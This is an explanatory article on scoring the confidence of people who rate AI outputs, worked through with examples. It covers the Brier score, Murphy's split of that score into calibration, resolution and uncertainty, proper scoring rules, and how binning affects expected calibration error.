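# Calibration and Resolution in Scoring the Confidence of People Who Rate AI Outputs

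## What is scored when a rater states a confidence

Calibration and resolution are two properties of the probabilities that people attach to their judgments. Meteorologists developed them for weather forecasts, but they apply whenever people say how sure they are and someone later finds out what was true. This includes raters, who judge the outputs of AI systems and state their confidence in those judgments. A rater may do well on one property and badly on the other, but the Brier score, a standard measure of stated probabilities, combines both in a single number.

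### The rating task

A rater reads a question and an AI system's answer to it, then writes down the probability that the answer is correct. The organisers later compare that probability with a trusted label, which records whether the answer was correct.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, set the task in nearly this bare form. Each participant saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice or trivia, with a language model's answer and explanation, and gave the probability that each answer was correct. One question was what a moving 1.5 kg cart and a resting 0.5 kg cart have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, correctly answered "velocity" and explained that two bodies that stick together move off together. The participants never saw the probability that the model had internally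 assigned to its answer. They had to judge from its text and their own knowledge, and most of them knew little about the subjects.

The trusted label is often also a human judgment, made more carefully. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people rate 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and compared their ratings with "golden" labels from especially good raters. The ordinary raters could choose among five ratings, such as "Disputed" or "Unsupported", which the researchers collapsed into accurate and inaccurate because this kind of scoring needs an outcome that is either 1 or 0. They counted "Can't confidently assess" as an error. A rater who states probabilities can express the same doubt better with a number in the middle of the scale. But no scale can correct for a wrong label. A rater who is 95% confident that an answer is fine, and is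 right, will look badly overconfident if the label is mistaken.

Overseers of AI want a confidence rating because they cannot check every judgment themselves. It can help them decide which judgments to trust, which to send to a second rater, and which to use in training a model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tried the simplest version of this, keeping only the judgments above a confidence cut-off. Human judges read a debate between two AI systems, picked the statement they thought true, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Accuracy was 61.3% over all judgments, 74.0% over those with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% over those with a confidence of at least 85, which made up only 27.6% of the total. So the ratings carried information about accuracy, and most of the gain came at the lower cut-off.

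Jain and colleagues accepted an AI rater's verdict when the AI's confidence exceeded 0.62 and otherwise took the majority vote of the human raters. This gave 89.3% accuracy, against 87.7% for the AI alone. Whether a human rater's stated confidence could be used the same way depends on how well it tracks the rater's accuracy.

### Confidence in the answer and confidence in the verdict

A rater who writes "70%" might mean *confidence in the answer*, the stated probability that the AI's answer is correct, or *confidence in the verdict*, the stated probability that the rater's own judgment of the answer ("correct" or "wrong") is right.

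In the carts example, suppose a rater finds the explanation suspicious and thinks there is only a 30% chance that "velocity" is the correct answer. Their confidence in the answer is 0.3. Their verdict is "wrong", and their confidence in that verdict is 0.7. Both numbers express the same belief, but they are scored against different events. The AI's answer was correct and the verdict was mistaken, so the outcome is 1 for confidence in the answer and 0 for confidence in the verdict.

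Psychologists already have names for this distinction. Ferrell (1995), in *A model for realism of confidence judgments*, contrasted "full-range, probability-true" questions with "half-range, probability-correct" questions. A full-range question might ask for the probability, from 0 to 1, that a stimulus was a signal and not just noise. In a half-range question, a person might choose the heavier of two weights and then give the probability that the choice was correct. These answers should run only from 0.5 to 1, because anyone who gives their choice a probability below 0.5 should have chosen the other weight. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, draw a similar line between "type 1" performance, which is how well an observer distinguishes states of the world, and "type 2" performance, which is how well the observer's confidence separates their own correct responses from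 their errors. When a person rates an AI's answer, the answer is part of the world being judged, and the rater's verdict is the response.

Some designs collect both numbers at once. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a judge divides 100% between two candidate answers, say 70% for A and 30% for B, and the larger share is also the judge's confidence in having picked the right one. Other designs collect a number that is not clearly a probability. Carro and colleagues labelled the bottom of their scale "not at all confident". A judge who guesses between two statements will be right about half the time and so should write 50 on a probability scale, but this label encourages the judge to write 0. That does not harm their filtering, which uses only the order of the ratings, but it would matter a good deal if somebody used the ratings to calculate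 a Brier score.

### The base rate and the Brier score

The base rate is the share of AI answers in the set that are correct. It depends on the AI system and the choice of questions, not on the rater. Steyvers and colleagues, for instance, picked questions across the whole range of the models' own confidence, which produced base rates on the trivia questions of 55% for GPT-3.5, 50% for Google's PaLM 2 and 63% for GPT-4o. A different selection from the same question banks would have produced different base rates.

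The Brier score for a single item is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event came true and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of items is the mean of their individual scores. A perfect score is 0, and a rater who states certainty and is wrong every time scores 1. The table gives the suspicious rater's scores on the carts and on two other invented items, once for each kind of confidence.

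| Item | AI answer | Confidence in the answer | Squared difference | Verdict | Confidence in the verdict | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carts | correct (1) | 0.3 | 0.49 | "wrong", mistaken (0) | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Second item | correct (1) | 0.9 | 0.01 | "correct", right (1) | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Third item | wrong (0) | 0.2 | 0.04 | "wrong", right (1) | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Mean | | | 0.18 | | | 0.18 |

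The two codings give the same score on every row because a verdict of "wrong" turns *p* into 1 − *p* and *y* into 1 − *y*, which changes the sign of the difference between them but not its size. The total Brier score therefore does not depend on which kind of confidence the organisers recorded, although the calibration and resolution they compute from the same ratings can.

We can compare the rater's 0.18 with the score of someone who cannot tell one answer from another but knows the base rate, here two in three, and states it every time. That person scores 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. The rater does better than both despite the carts, although three items are too few to conclude much.

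The baseline for judging a rater's score depends on how often the AI system is correct. If half of its answers are correct, a rater who always states the base rate as their confidence scores 0.25. If nine in ten are correct, that rater scores 0.09. A score of 0.15 is therefore respectable on the first set of answers but poor on the second. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across sets of events with different frequencies, even by dividing each score by its baseline, because that also rescales the differences due to skill.

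The Brier score is named after Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau. Forecasters had long complained that verification schemes tempted them to forecast whatever would score well instead of what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a scheme for rain probabilities that would avoid this. He added up the squared differences for "rain" and for "no rain", so his score is twice the modern one and runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. In his example of ten forecasts and three occasions of rain, the forecaster scored 0.19 and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, or 0.095 and 0.21 on the modern scale. On that scale, a forecaster who ruled out rain all ten times because dry weather was more common would have scored 0.30, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time.

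Readers who compare published scores have to check the sign as well as the range. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that lower scores are better in some of the literature and higher scores are better in the rest. MacKay, for example, puts a minus sign in front.

### Why an honest statement scores best

Brier's scheme works because of a property that statisticians call strict propriety. Suppose a rater believes that an answer is correct with probability *q* but writes down *p*. As far as the rater can tell, the outcome will be 1 with probability *q* and 0 with probability 1 − *q*, so the score they should expect is

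*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right-hand side does not contain *p*, so nothing the rater writes can change it. The second term is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. A rater who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.21. Writing 90% raises the expected score to 0.25, and writing 100% raises it to 0.30.

Some simple rules lack this property. Suppose the organisers used the absolute difference between *p* and *y* instead of its square. A rater who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, and so would do best to claim certainty about every answer that seemed more likely right than wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel call a scoring rule proper if no statement has a better expected score than the true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse one. A rule that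 gave everyone the same score would be proper but not strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of the idea to John McCarthy in 1956.

The logarithmic score, like the Brier score, is strictly proper. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the logarithm of the probability they had placed on the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round of debate. A judge who gives the correct answer zero probability loses infinitely many points under that rule, but 1 point under the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two strictly proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so propriety alone does not determine which rule to use.

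The argument above also does not settle how to pay raters, because it assumes that they want the best expected score. MacKay shows that it fails when the reward is not proportional to the score, as with a bonus above some threshold or a prize for first place. Someone in second place near the end of a tournament has a better chance of winning if they exaggerate their confidence. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour, showed them the score they would receive under either outcome, and ranked them on a leaderboard by average score. They asked the judges to maximise that average, which is the right target, but a judge who cared more about rank would have had some reason to gamble.

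A strictly proper scoring rule gives raters a reason to report what they believe, but their beliefs may still be a poor guide to which answers are correct.

### Calibration and resolution in plain terms

A rater is calibrated if the answers they give a particular probability of being correct turn out to be correct that often. If they say 80% about each of fifty answers, forty should be correct.

A rater's confidence has resolution if answers given different probabilities turn out to be correct at different rates. For example, a rater judges 100 AI answers, of which 60 are correct. The rater gives 50 of them a 90% chance of being correct, and 45 are. The rater gives the other 50 a 30% chance, and 15 are. The rater has separated a mostly correct half from a mostly incorrect half.

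A rater who wrote 60% next to each of a hundred answers would be perfectly calibrated if 60 of them were correct, but those confidences would not help separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones. Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, makes the same point about rain, where the long-run frequency is always a calibrated forecast but not a very informative one. Brier had found the opposite fault in 85 real forecasts. The forecast probabilities were somewhat related to how often it rained but did not match the observed frequencies, and he advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

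"Reliability" and "calibration" each have more than one meaning. Bröcker, like most writers on forecasting, calls a calibrated forecast "reliable", while Fleming and Lau list "reliability" among the names for the ability to tell one's correct judgments from one's errors, which is close to resolution. Teams that manage annotators use "calibration" for sessions in which raters practise on shared examples until they all apply a rubric in the same way. Two raters who have learned to mark every unsupported claim as inaccurate are calibrated in that sense, but they may never have stated a probability, and might both be wildly overconfident if they did.

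Research on human judges of AI debates also uses the word "calibration" loosely. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a study with 21 human judges, uses the Brier score as its measure of "calibration". *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise treats the Brier score as a measure of "overall calibration quality", and reports that calibration improved when judges read a debate because their score fell from 0.272 to 0.231. The judges' probabilities did improve, but the total score alone can't show whether their numbers moved closer to the true frequencies or they became better at telling true claims from false ones.

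## Splitting the Brier score into three terms

The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate these two kinds of improvement. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, wrote the score as

Brier score = reliability term − resolution + uncertainty term.

The reliability term measures calibration error, so 0 is perfect. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, remark that "miscalibration" would be a better name. Resolution measures how far the success rates at different stated probabilities are from the base rate. It is subtracted because more resolution improves the score, and lower Brier scores are better. The uncertainty term is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and the rater cannot change it.

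### The derivation

Suppose a rater states their confidence in each of *N* answers using only a few values (10%, 20% and so on). Answers with the same stated probability form a group. For group *k*, let *p*ₖ be the stated probability, *n*ₖ the number of answers, and *r*ₖ the success rate, meaning the share of those answers that are correct. Let *b* be the base rate over all *N* answers. As before, *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

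The first step is to add and subtract the group's success rate inside the squared difference. For any answer in group *k*,

(*p*ₖ − *y*)² = [(*p*ₖ − *r*ₖ) + (*r*ₖ − *y*)]² = (*p*ₖ − *r*ₖ)² + 2(*p*ₖ − *r*ₖ)(*r*ₖ − *y*) + (*r*ₖ − *y*)².

Now average over the group. The piece (*p*ₖ − *r*ₖ)² is the same for every answer, so averaging leaves it alone. The piece with the 2 in front disappears, because *r*ₖ is the average of *y* in the group and the differences *r*ₖ − *y* therefore cancel out. In the last piece, a share *r*ₖ of the answers contribute (1 − *r*ₖ)² and the remaining share 1 − *r*ₖ contribute *r*ₖ², which averages to *r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ). The group's mean squared difference is therefore

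(*p*ₖ − *r*ₖ)² + *r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ).

If a rater gives 80% confidence to each of ten answers and six are correct, the Brier score is 0.2² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.28. Scoring the answers one at a time gives the same result, because the six correct answers contribute 0.04 each and the four incorrect ones contribute 0.64 each, for a mean of 0.28.

To get the score for the whole set, weight each group by its share of the answers and add up. With Σ for the sum over all groups,

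Brier score = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *r*ₖ)² + Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) *r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ).

The left sum is the reliability term. The right sum is the variance of the outcomes within the groups, which still depends on both the rater's skill and the difficulty of the set. If nearly all of the AI's answers are correct, that variance will be small however the rater sorts them.

The second step separates the two. The weighted average of the success rates is the base rate, so the variance inside the groups equals *b* − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) *r*ₖ². For the same reason, the spread of the success rates around the base rate, Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*r*ₖ − *b*)², equals Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) *r*ₖ² − *b*². The two quantities add up to *b* − *b*², or *b*(1 − *b*), so the variance inside the groups must be *b*(1 − *b*) minus the spread. Putting that into the formula for the score gives

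Brier score = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *r*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*r*ₖ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*),

which is Murphy's reliability term, minus his resolution, plus his uncertainty term.

This is the standard division of a variance into within-group and between-group parts. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derive the split in much the same way and show that two more terms appear when answers with different stated probabilities share a group. The three-term equation holds exactly for any set of ratings if all the answers in each group have the same stated probability.

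### The range of each term

The uncertainty term runs from 0, when the AI's answers are all correct or all wrong, to 0.25, when half are correct. The reliability term runs from 0 to 1, and reaches 1 only for a rater who is certain about every answer and wrong every time. Resolution runs from 0 to the value of the uncertainty term, because the variance inside the groups cannot be negative. That limit is 0.21 if 70% of the answers are correct and 0.0475 if 95% are, so a resolution that looks tiny may be close to the best possible.

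Resolution is highest when every group contains only correct answers or only wrong ones, whatever numbers the rater assigned to them. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) gives the deliberately absurd example of a stock analyst who assigns 0, 20%, 40% and so on to the occasions when the Dow Jones average goes up, and 10%, 30%, 50% and so on to all the others. The analyst has perfect resolution, but a client who took the percentages at face value would lose money.

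A rater can also have perfect resolution while getting things exactly backwards. If 70% of the answers are correct and the rater says 10% for every correct answer and 90% for every wrong one, their resolution is a perfect 0.21, but their reliability term and Brier score are both 0.81. High resolution therefore shows that the ratings contain information about which answers are correct, but someone still has to check whether higher ratings go with correct answers. Anyone who never states the same number twice also gets perfect resolution, but this is not evidence that their ratings are informative, because a group of one answer is always all correct or all wrong.

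### Three raters and one hundred answers

Three invented raters judge the same 100 AI answers, of which 70 are correct. Rater A gives every answer a 70% chance of being correct. Rater B gives 60 answers a 95% chance, and 54 of those are correct. B gives the other 40 a 60% chance, and 16 of those are correct. Rater C gives all 70 correct answers a 60% chance and all 30 wrong ones a 40% chance. The first table shows how much each group of answers with the same rating adds to the reliability term and to resolution.

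| Rater | Stated probability | Answers | Correct | Success rate | Adds to reliability term | Adds to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 100 | 70 | 0.7 | 1 × 0² = 0 | 1 × 0² = 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.05² = 0.0015 | 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.024 |
| B | 0.6 | 40 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016 | 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.036 |
| C | 0.6 | 70 | 70 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.4² = 0.112 | 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063 |
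| C | 0.4 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.048 | 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.147 |

Adding up each rater's groups gives the three terms and the score.

| Rater | Reliability term | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.0175 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.1675 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

We can check B's score without the decomposition by averaging the squared errors. The 54 correct answers at 95% add 0.05² each, or 0.135 in all, and the 6 wrong ones add 0.95² each, or 5.415. The 16 correct answers at 60% add 0.4² each, or 2.56, and the 24 wrong ones add 0.6² each, or 8.64. The total is 16.75, which averages 0.1675 over the 100 answers. More than half of it comes from the 24 wrong answers that B rated at 60%.

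B and C have almost the same score for opposite reasons. B's ratings are fairly well calibrated, but they don't cleanly separate correct answers from wrong ones. Six of the answers B rated 95 were wrong, and sixteen of those B rated 60 were correct. C separates the answers perfectly but gives ratings that are far too cautious. An organiser who saw only the scores, 0.1675 and 0.16, would have no reason to treat the two raters differently, even though only C found every one of the AI's errors.

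Merkle and Hartman note that if two forecasters have the same Brier score, neither can be better than the other on both calibration and resolution. When both rate the same set of answers, this follows from the formula, because the uncertainty term is the same for both, so the reliability term minus resolution must be the same too. Merkle and Hartman also say more broadly that better calibration goes with worse discrimination, but the formula does not require this of raters whose scores differ. A rater who said 100% about the 70 correct answers and 0% about the 30 wrong ones would be better than B on both calibration and resolution.

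Forecasters often draw these quantities in a *reliability diagram*, which plots each group's success rate against its stated probability. Perfectly calibrated groups lie on the diagonal. A rater who cannot tell answers apart produces points on a horizontal line at the base rate. The reliability term is the weighted average of the squared vertical distances from the points to the diagonal, and resolution is the same average for the distances to the horizontal line. B's points are 0.05 and 0.2 from the diagonal, and 0.2 and 0.3 from the horizontal line at 0.7. Each point is closer to the diagonal than to the line, so each group improves B's score relative to stating the base rate. Yates reproduces the diagram of a Chicago weather forecaster whose rain forecasts came much closer to perfect calibration than to perfect resolution, which would require every point to be at the top or bottom of the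 diagram.

All of these figures are for confidence in the answer. The total score would be the same for confidence in the verdict, but the split can change completely. Suppose each rater gives the verdict "correct" when their confidence in the answer is above 50% and "wrong" when it is below. A and B then call every answer correct, so their figures stay the same. C's 40% confidence in each wrong answer becomes 60% confidence in the verdict "wrong", so C is now 60% confident in all 100 verdicts. All 100 are right, so the uncertainty term is 0. Resolution, which was perfect for C's confidence in the answer, is also 0 because C's confidence in the verdict never varies. The reliability term is still 0.16. A published resolution is hard to interpret unless the organisers say which kind of confidence they scored.

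### The terms as differences between scores

Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, showed that each term is also a Brier score or a difference between two of them. The calculation needs three sets of probabilities for the same answers: the ones that the rater stated, the recalibrated ones, which replace each stated value with the success rate of its group, and the base rate repeated for every answer. Then

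reliability term = score of the stated probabilities − score of the recalibrated ones,

resolution = score of the base rate − score of the recalibrated probabilities,

uncertainty term = score of the base rate.

Recalibration sets *p*ₖ equal to *r*ₖ, which removes the reliability term in the derivation above. The score of the recalibrated probabilities is therefore just the variance inside the groups.

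If we recalibrate B, the 95s become 90s and the 60s become 40s, and the score falls from 0.1675 to 0.15. That drop of 0.0175 is B's reliability term, and the gap between 0.15 and the base rate's score of 0.21 is B's resolution, 0.06. If we recalibrate C, the 60s become 100s and the 40s become 0s, and the score falls from 0.16 to 0. Recalibration doesn't change A's score. So the reliability term is the part of a rater's score that someone else could remove by relabelling the rater's numbers, and resolution is the recalibrated score's advantage over the base rate. Both figures rely on hindsight, because the recalibration uses the same 100 trusted labels it is scored against. Recalibration would usually help less on new answers.

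A rater scores better than always stating the base rate when their resolution is larger than their reliability term. Siegert (2018), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls forecasts that fail this test "useless" and gives an example of how easily this can happen. The true probability of an event is equally likely to be 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%. The forecaster states it exactly in the first five cases but says 100% when it is 55%. That one overconfident forecast raises the reliability term to about 0.034, while resolution is about 0.029, so always saying 30%, the base rate, would score better.

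Subtracting the uncertainty term can also change which of two people looks better. Yates imagines diagnostician A with a Brier score of 0.13 and diagnostician B with 0.23, where lower is better. But 10% of A's patients had the disease, against 45% of B's, so their uncertainty terms are 0.09 and 0.2475. A therefore scored 0.04 worse than always forecasting the base rate would have, and B scored 0.0175 better. Yates concludes that B is the more skilled. B did beat their base rate and A did not, but MacKay's warning about comparing scores across different base rates still applies to the size of the gap.

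Siegert's version also shows that the recalibration and the reference are both choices. The base rate is often too easy to beat as a reference. Suppose that 50 of our 100 answers are about history, of which 45 are correct, and 50 are about physics, of which 25 are correct. Someone who knows only these two rates, and says 90% for every history answer and 50% for every physics answer, scores 0.17, which is barely worse than rater B's 0.1675. With each subject's success rate as the reference, B's resolution drops from 0.06 to 0.02. B's reliability term stays the same because it doesn't depend on the reference.

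The size of the reliability term also depends on how the forecasts are recalibrated. Siegert took 27 years of forecasts of whether the coming European summer would be warmer than the previous one. The forecasts scored 0.139, against 0.241 for the base rate. When he sorted the forecasts into five ranges and replaced each one with the success rate of its range, the score fell to 0.116. When he fitted a smooth logistic curve instead, it fell only to 0.128. The reliability term was therefore about 0.022 by the first method and 0.010 by the second. With Murphy's group success rates, neither the reliability term nor resolution can be negative. Other recalibrations can make the score worse, and when they do, Siegert advises leaving the forecasts as they are and counting the reliability term as 0.

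### Earlier partitions and the factor of two

Yates credits Sanders with splitting the score before Murphy did. In 1963, Sanders published the two-term formula that appears halfway through the derivation, which adds the reliability term to the variance inside the groups. He called that variance "resolution", so in his papers a lower resolution is better. Murphy described several partitions in 1972 and 1973, and most psychologists adopted the last one.

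According to Murphy, his new measure of reliability was linearly related to the one in the original partition, but his new measure of resolution was not. The algebra in Yates explains the difference, since Sanders's resolution equals the uncertainty term minus Murphy's. Lower values are therefore better on Sanders's measure, and higher values are better on Murphy's. When raters judge the same set of answers, the uncertainty term is fixed, so the two measures always rank them in the same order. For raters A, B and C, Sanders's resolution is 0.21, 0.15 and 0, and Murphy's is 0, 0.06 and 0.21. The measures can disagree when raters judge different sets. A rater who says 90% about every answer in a set where 90% are correct has a Sanders resolution of 0.09, which looks better than B's 0.15, even though this rater hasn't distinguished between any of the answers. Murphy's resolution is 0 for that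 rater and 0.06 for B.

The "vector" in Murphy's title is a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome. With two outcomes, the vector form doubles each of the three terms, as it doubled the total in Brier's original score. In this form, B has a reliability term of 0.035, a resolution of 0.12, an uncertainty term of 0.42 and a Brier score of 0.335.

Merkle and Hartman use this form. Their reliability term runs from 0 to 2. Their resolution and uncertainty terms run from 0 to 0.5 for questions with two outcomes, and from 0 to 0.75 for questions with four. Raters with a resolution of 0.12 in one study and raters with a resolution of 0.06 in another may therefore be equally good.

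### The same split for other scores

Siegert's score differences do not depend on squaring. Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits into uncertainty, resolution and reliability terms in the same way, and that the resolution and reliability terms are never negative. In 1982, DeGroot and Fienberg had already shown this for events with two outcomes. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) extended the split beyond probabilities to forecasts of averages and other single numbers. Pohle applied it to American economists' forecasts of inflation and growth, which are much worse for the next quarter than for the current one. The forecasts showed no sign of miscalibration, and he traced the decline to a loss of resolution. The economists had little information about the next quarter, and recalibrating their forecasts would not have added any.

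Bröcker's general version replaces the squared distance with a *divergence*, the extra penalty someone should expect for stating one probability when another is true. For the Brier score, the divergence is the squared difference between the two probabilities. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the rater gave to what happened, and its divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The reliability term is the average divergence between the stated probabilities and the success rates, and resolution is the average divergence between the base rate and the success rates. The uncertainty term is again the score of always stating the base rate, which for the logarithmic score is the entropy of the outcomes. With natural logarithms, the results for our three raters are as follows.

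| Rater | Reliability term | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| B | 0.045 | 0.147 | 0.611 | 0.509 |
| C | 0.511 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.511 |

Under the logarithmic score, A is still calibrated but has no resolution, and C still has the maximum possible resolution. But B now scores slightly better than C, whereas C had the better Brier score. Relative to the base rate's score, the logarithmic score penalizes C's underconfidence more than the Brier score does.

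Both scores had to rank C above B on resolution. Somebody who sees only C's ratings can imitate B's by writing 95% with probability 54/70 when C says 60%, and with probability 6/30 when C says 40%, and writing 60% otherwise. On average this reproduces B's record exactly, but B's ratings can't be used to reproduce C's in the same way. In Bröcker's terminology, taken from DeGroot and Fienberg, C's ratings are *sufficient* for B's. He proved that ratings which are sufficient for others have at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score. He also pointed out that this does not settle the total score when the ratings are miscalibrated, because a large enough reliability term can outweigh the extra resolution, which is how C can come second despite having all of B's information and more.

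## How bins change the measured calibration error

So far, we have grouped answers together only if the rater gave them exactly the same probability. But a rater who can write any whole percentage may use dozens of values, some of them only once, and a single answer is too few to estimate a success rate well. So analysts usually sort the ratings into ranges, called bins, and treat each bin as a group. This makes the success rates steadier, but the measured calibration error depends on where the analyst puts the bin edges.

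### Expected calibration error

The usual binned measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. For each bin, the analyst takes the absolute gap between the mean confidence *p̄*ₖ and the success rate *r*ₖ, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) |*p̄*ₖ − *r*ₖ|.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, object to the name "expected calibration error" (ECE) because the formula gives an estimate from a sample, not an expectation in the statistical sense. They prefer to read the first "E" as "estimated".

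The squared version replaces each absolute gap with its square, so the sum is Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p̄*ₖ − *r*ₖ)². If every bin holds only one stated value, the mean confidence in the bin is that value, and the sum equals Murphy's reliability term. Many machine learning papers then take the square root, which returns the result to the scale of the confidences. Here are all three figures for the raters of the previous section, with one bin for each stated value.

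| Rater | ECE | Reliability term | Square root of the reliability term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.11 | 0.0175 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

B's ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.11. C is off by 0.4 on every answer, so C's ECE is 0.40. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020) prove in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* that the ECE is never larger than the square root of the squared version. The two are equal when all the gaps are the same size, as C's are. Otherwise squaring gives the large gaps more weight. The answers that B rated at 60% account for 73% of B's ECE but 91% of B's reliability term. Roelofs and colleagues use the squared version in their experiments because they think very badly calibrated predictions do the most harm in practice.

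### Equal widths and equal counts

Equal-width bins divide the scale evenly, for example into ten ranges of ten percentage points. According to Roelofs and colleagues, fifteen such bins are the most popular choice in machine learning. Equal-count bins have edges placed so that each bin holds the same number of ratings. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls the two methods "width binning" and "frequency binning".

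Equal-width bins have the same edges for every rater, which makes results easier to compare, but if most of someone's ratings are above 90%, one bin will hold most of the data. Equal-count bins avoid that problem, but their edges differ from one rater to the next. They also work badly when ratings are tied. Sixty of B's hundred ratings are exactly 95%, so splitting the hundred into two bins of fifty would put identical ratings in different bins.

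Whichever bins the analyst picks, the calculation should use the mean confidence in each bin, not the midpoint. *Classifier Calibration* shows that the midpoint can differ from the mean by up to half the bin's width. With five equal-width bins, the midpoint of the top bin is 90%. Because 90% of the answers that B rated at 95% are correct, a diagram that uses midpoints would show B as perfectly calibrated there, even though B is overconfident by 5 points.

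### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose rater D gives 50 answers a 60% chance of being correct, and 40 of them (80%) are correct. D gives another 50 answers a 90% chance, and 35 of them (70%) are correct. D's confidence is 20 points too low on the first 50 answers and 20 points too high on the rest. With a separate bin for each value, the ECE is 0.2. If both values share a bin, the mean confidence and the success rate are both 75%, so the ECE is 0. Even a simple split of the scale at 50% gives this result, because both values fall in the upper bin.

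*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proved that, with unlimited data, binning can understate the true calibration error, which is computed separately for every stated value, but never overstate it. A bin's gap is the average of the signed gaps of the values in it, so positive and negative gaps cancel. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, so a bin's measured error can't exceed the error of its values. The same holds for squares. Binning leaves the absolute version of the error unchanged when all the gaps in a bin have the same sign. B is overconfident at both values, so B's ECE is 0.11 even with a single bin. C's ECE drops from 0.40 to 0.16 because C's confidence is too low on the correct answers and too high on the wrong ones.

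With a single bin, the ECE is the difference between a rater's mean confidence and their success rate. The inequality in Wenger and colleagues implies that the true error is at least this large. With unlimited data, splitting existing bins can only raise the ECE or leave it unchanged, but using more bins with new edges can lower it. For example, a rater might say 45% about answers that are correct 65% of the time, and 55% about equally many that are correct 35% of the time. Two equal-width bins separate the two confidence values and give an ECE of 0.2, but three put both values in the middle bin and give an ECE of 0.

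Binning can hide almost all of the true calibration error. For any set of bins, Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. All the confidences are close to 50%, and within each bin the lower ones belong to events that always happen and the higher ones to events that never happen. A human rater is unlikely to behave like this, but the construction shows that a low binned error doesn't establish a low true error without some assumption about how the success rate changes inside a bin.

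In an experiment, they recalibrated an image classifier and measured its error (the square root of the squared calibration error) on 25,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With 15 bins the error was about 0.02, and with finer bins it was at least twice that. On the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, their results for the ECE itself were inconclusive because the margins of error were too wide. Hardly any rater will supply 25,000 judgments, and in small samples chance tends to push the measured error up. A binned figure for a person may therefore be too low because the bins are coarse, or too high because the sample is small.

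Roelofs and colleagues also define a measure that compares each separate rating with the success rate of its bin, and show that it is never smaller than the ordinary binned measure. This can reduce the cancellation. For D with a single bin, it gives 0.15, which is closer to the true 0.2. But it would also give 0.15 to a perfectly calibrated rater who used 60% and 90% equally often, because it compares both ratings with the bin's overall success rate of 75%.

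Errors can also cancel before anyone sorts the ratings into bins. Researchers who study classifiers normally compute the ECE from the model's confidence in the label it chose, as *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) does. The equivalent for a human rater is confidence in the verdict. Suppose a rater says 70% about 50 answers, of which 40 are correct, and 30% about 50 others, of which 20 are correct. The ECE for confidence in the answer is 0.1, because the rater consistently underrates the AI. Converting the ratings to confidence in the verdict makes all 100 of them 70%, since 30% confidence that an answer is correct means 70% confidence that it is wrong. The verdict "correct" is right 40 times and the verdict "wrong" is right 30 times, so 70 verdicts are right and the ECE is 0. An organiser who wants to know whether raters trust the AI too much or too little should therefore keep the ratings as confidence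 in the answer.

### Two more terms in the Brier score

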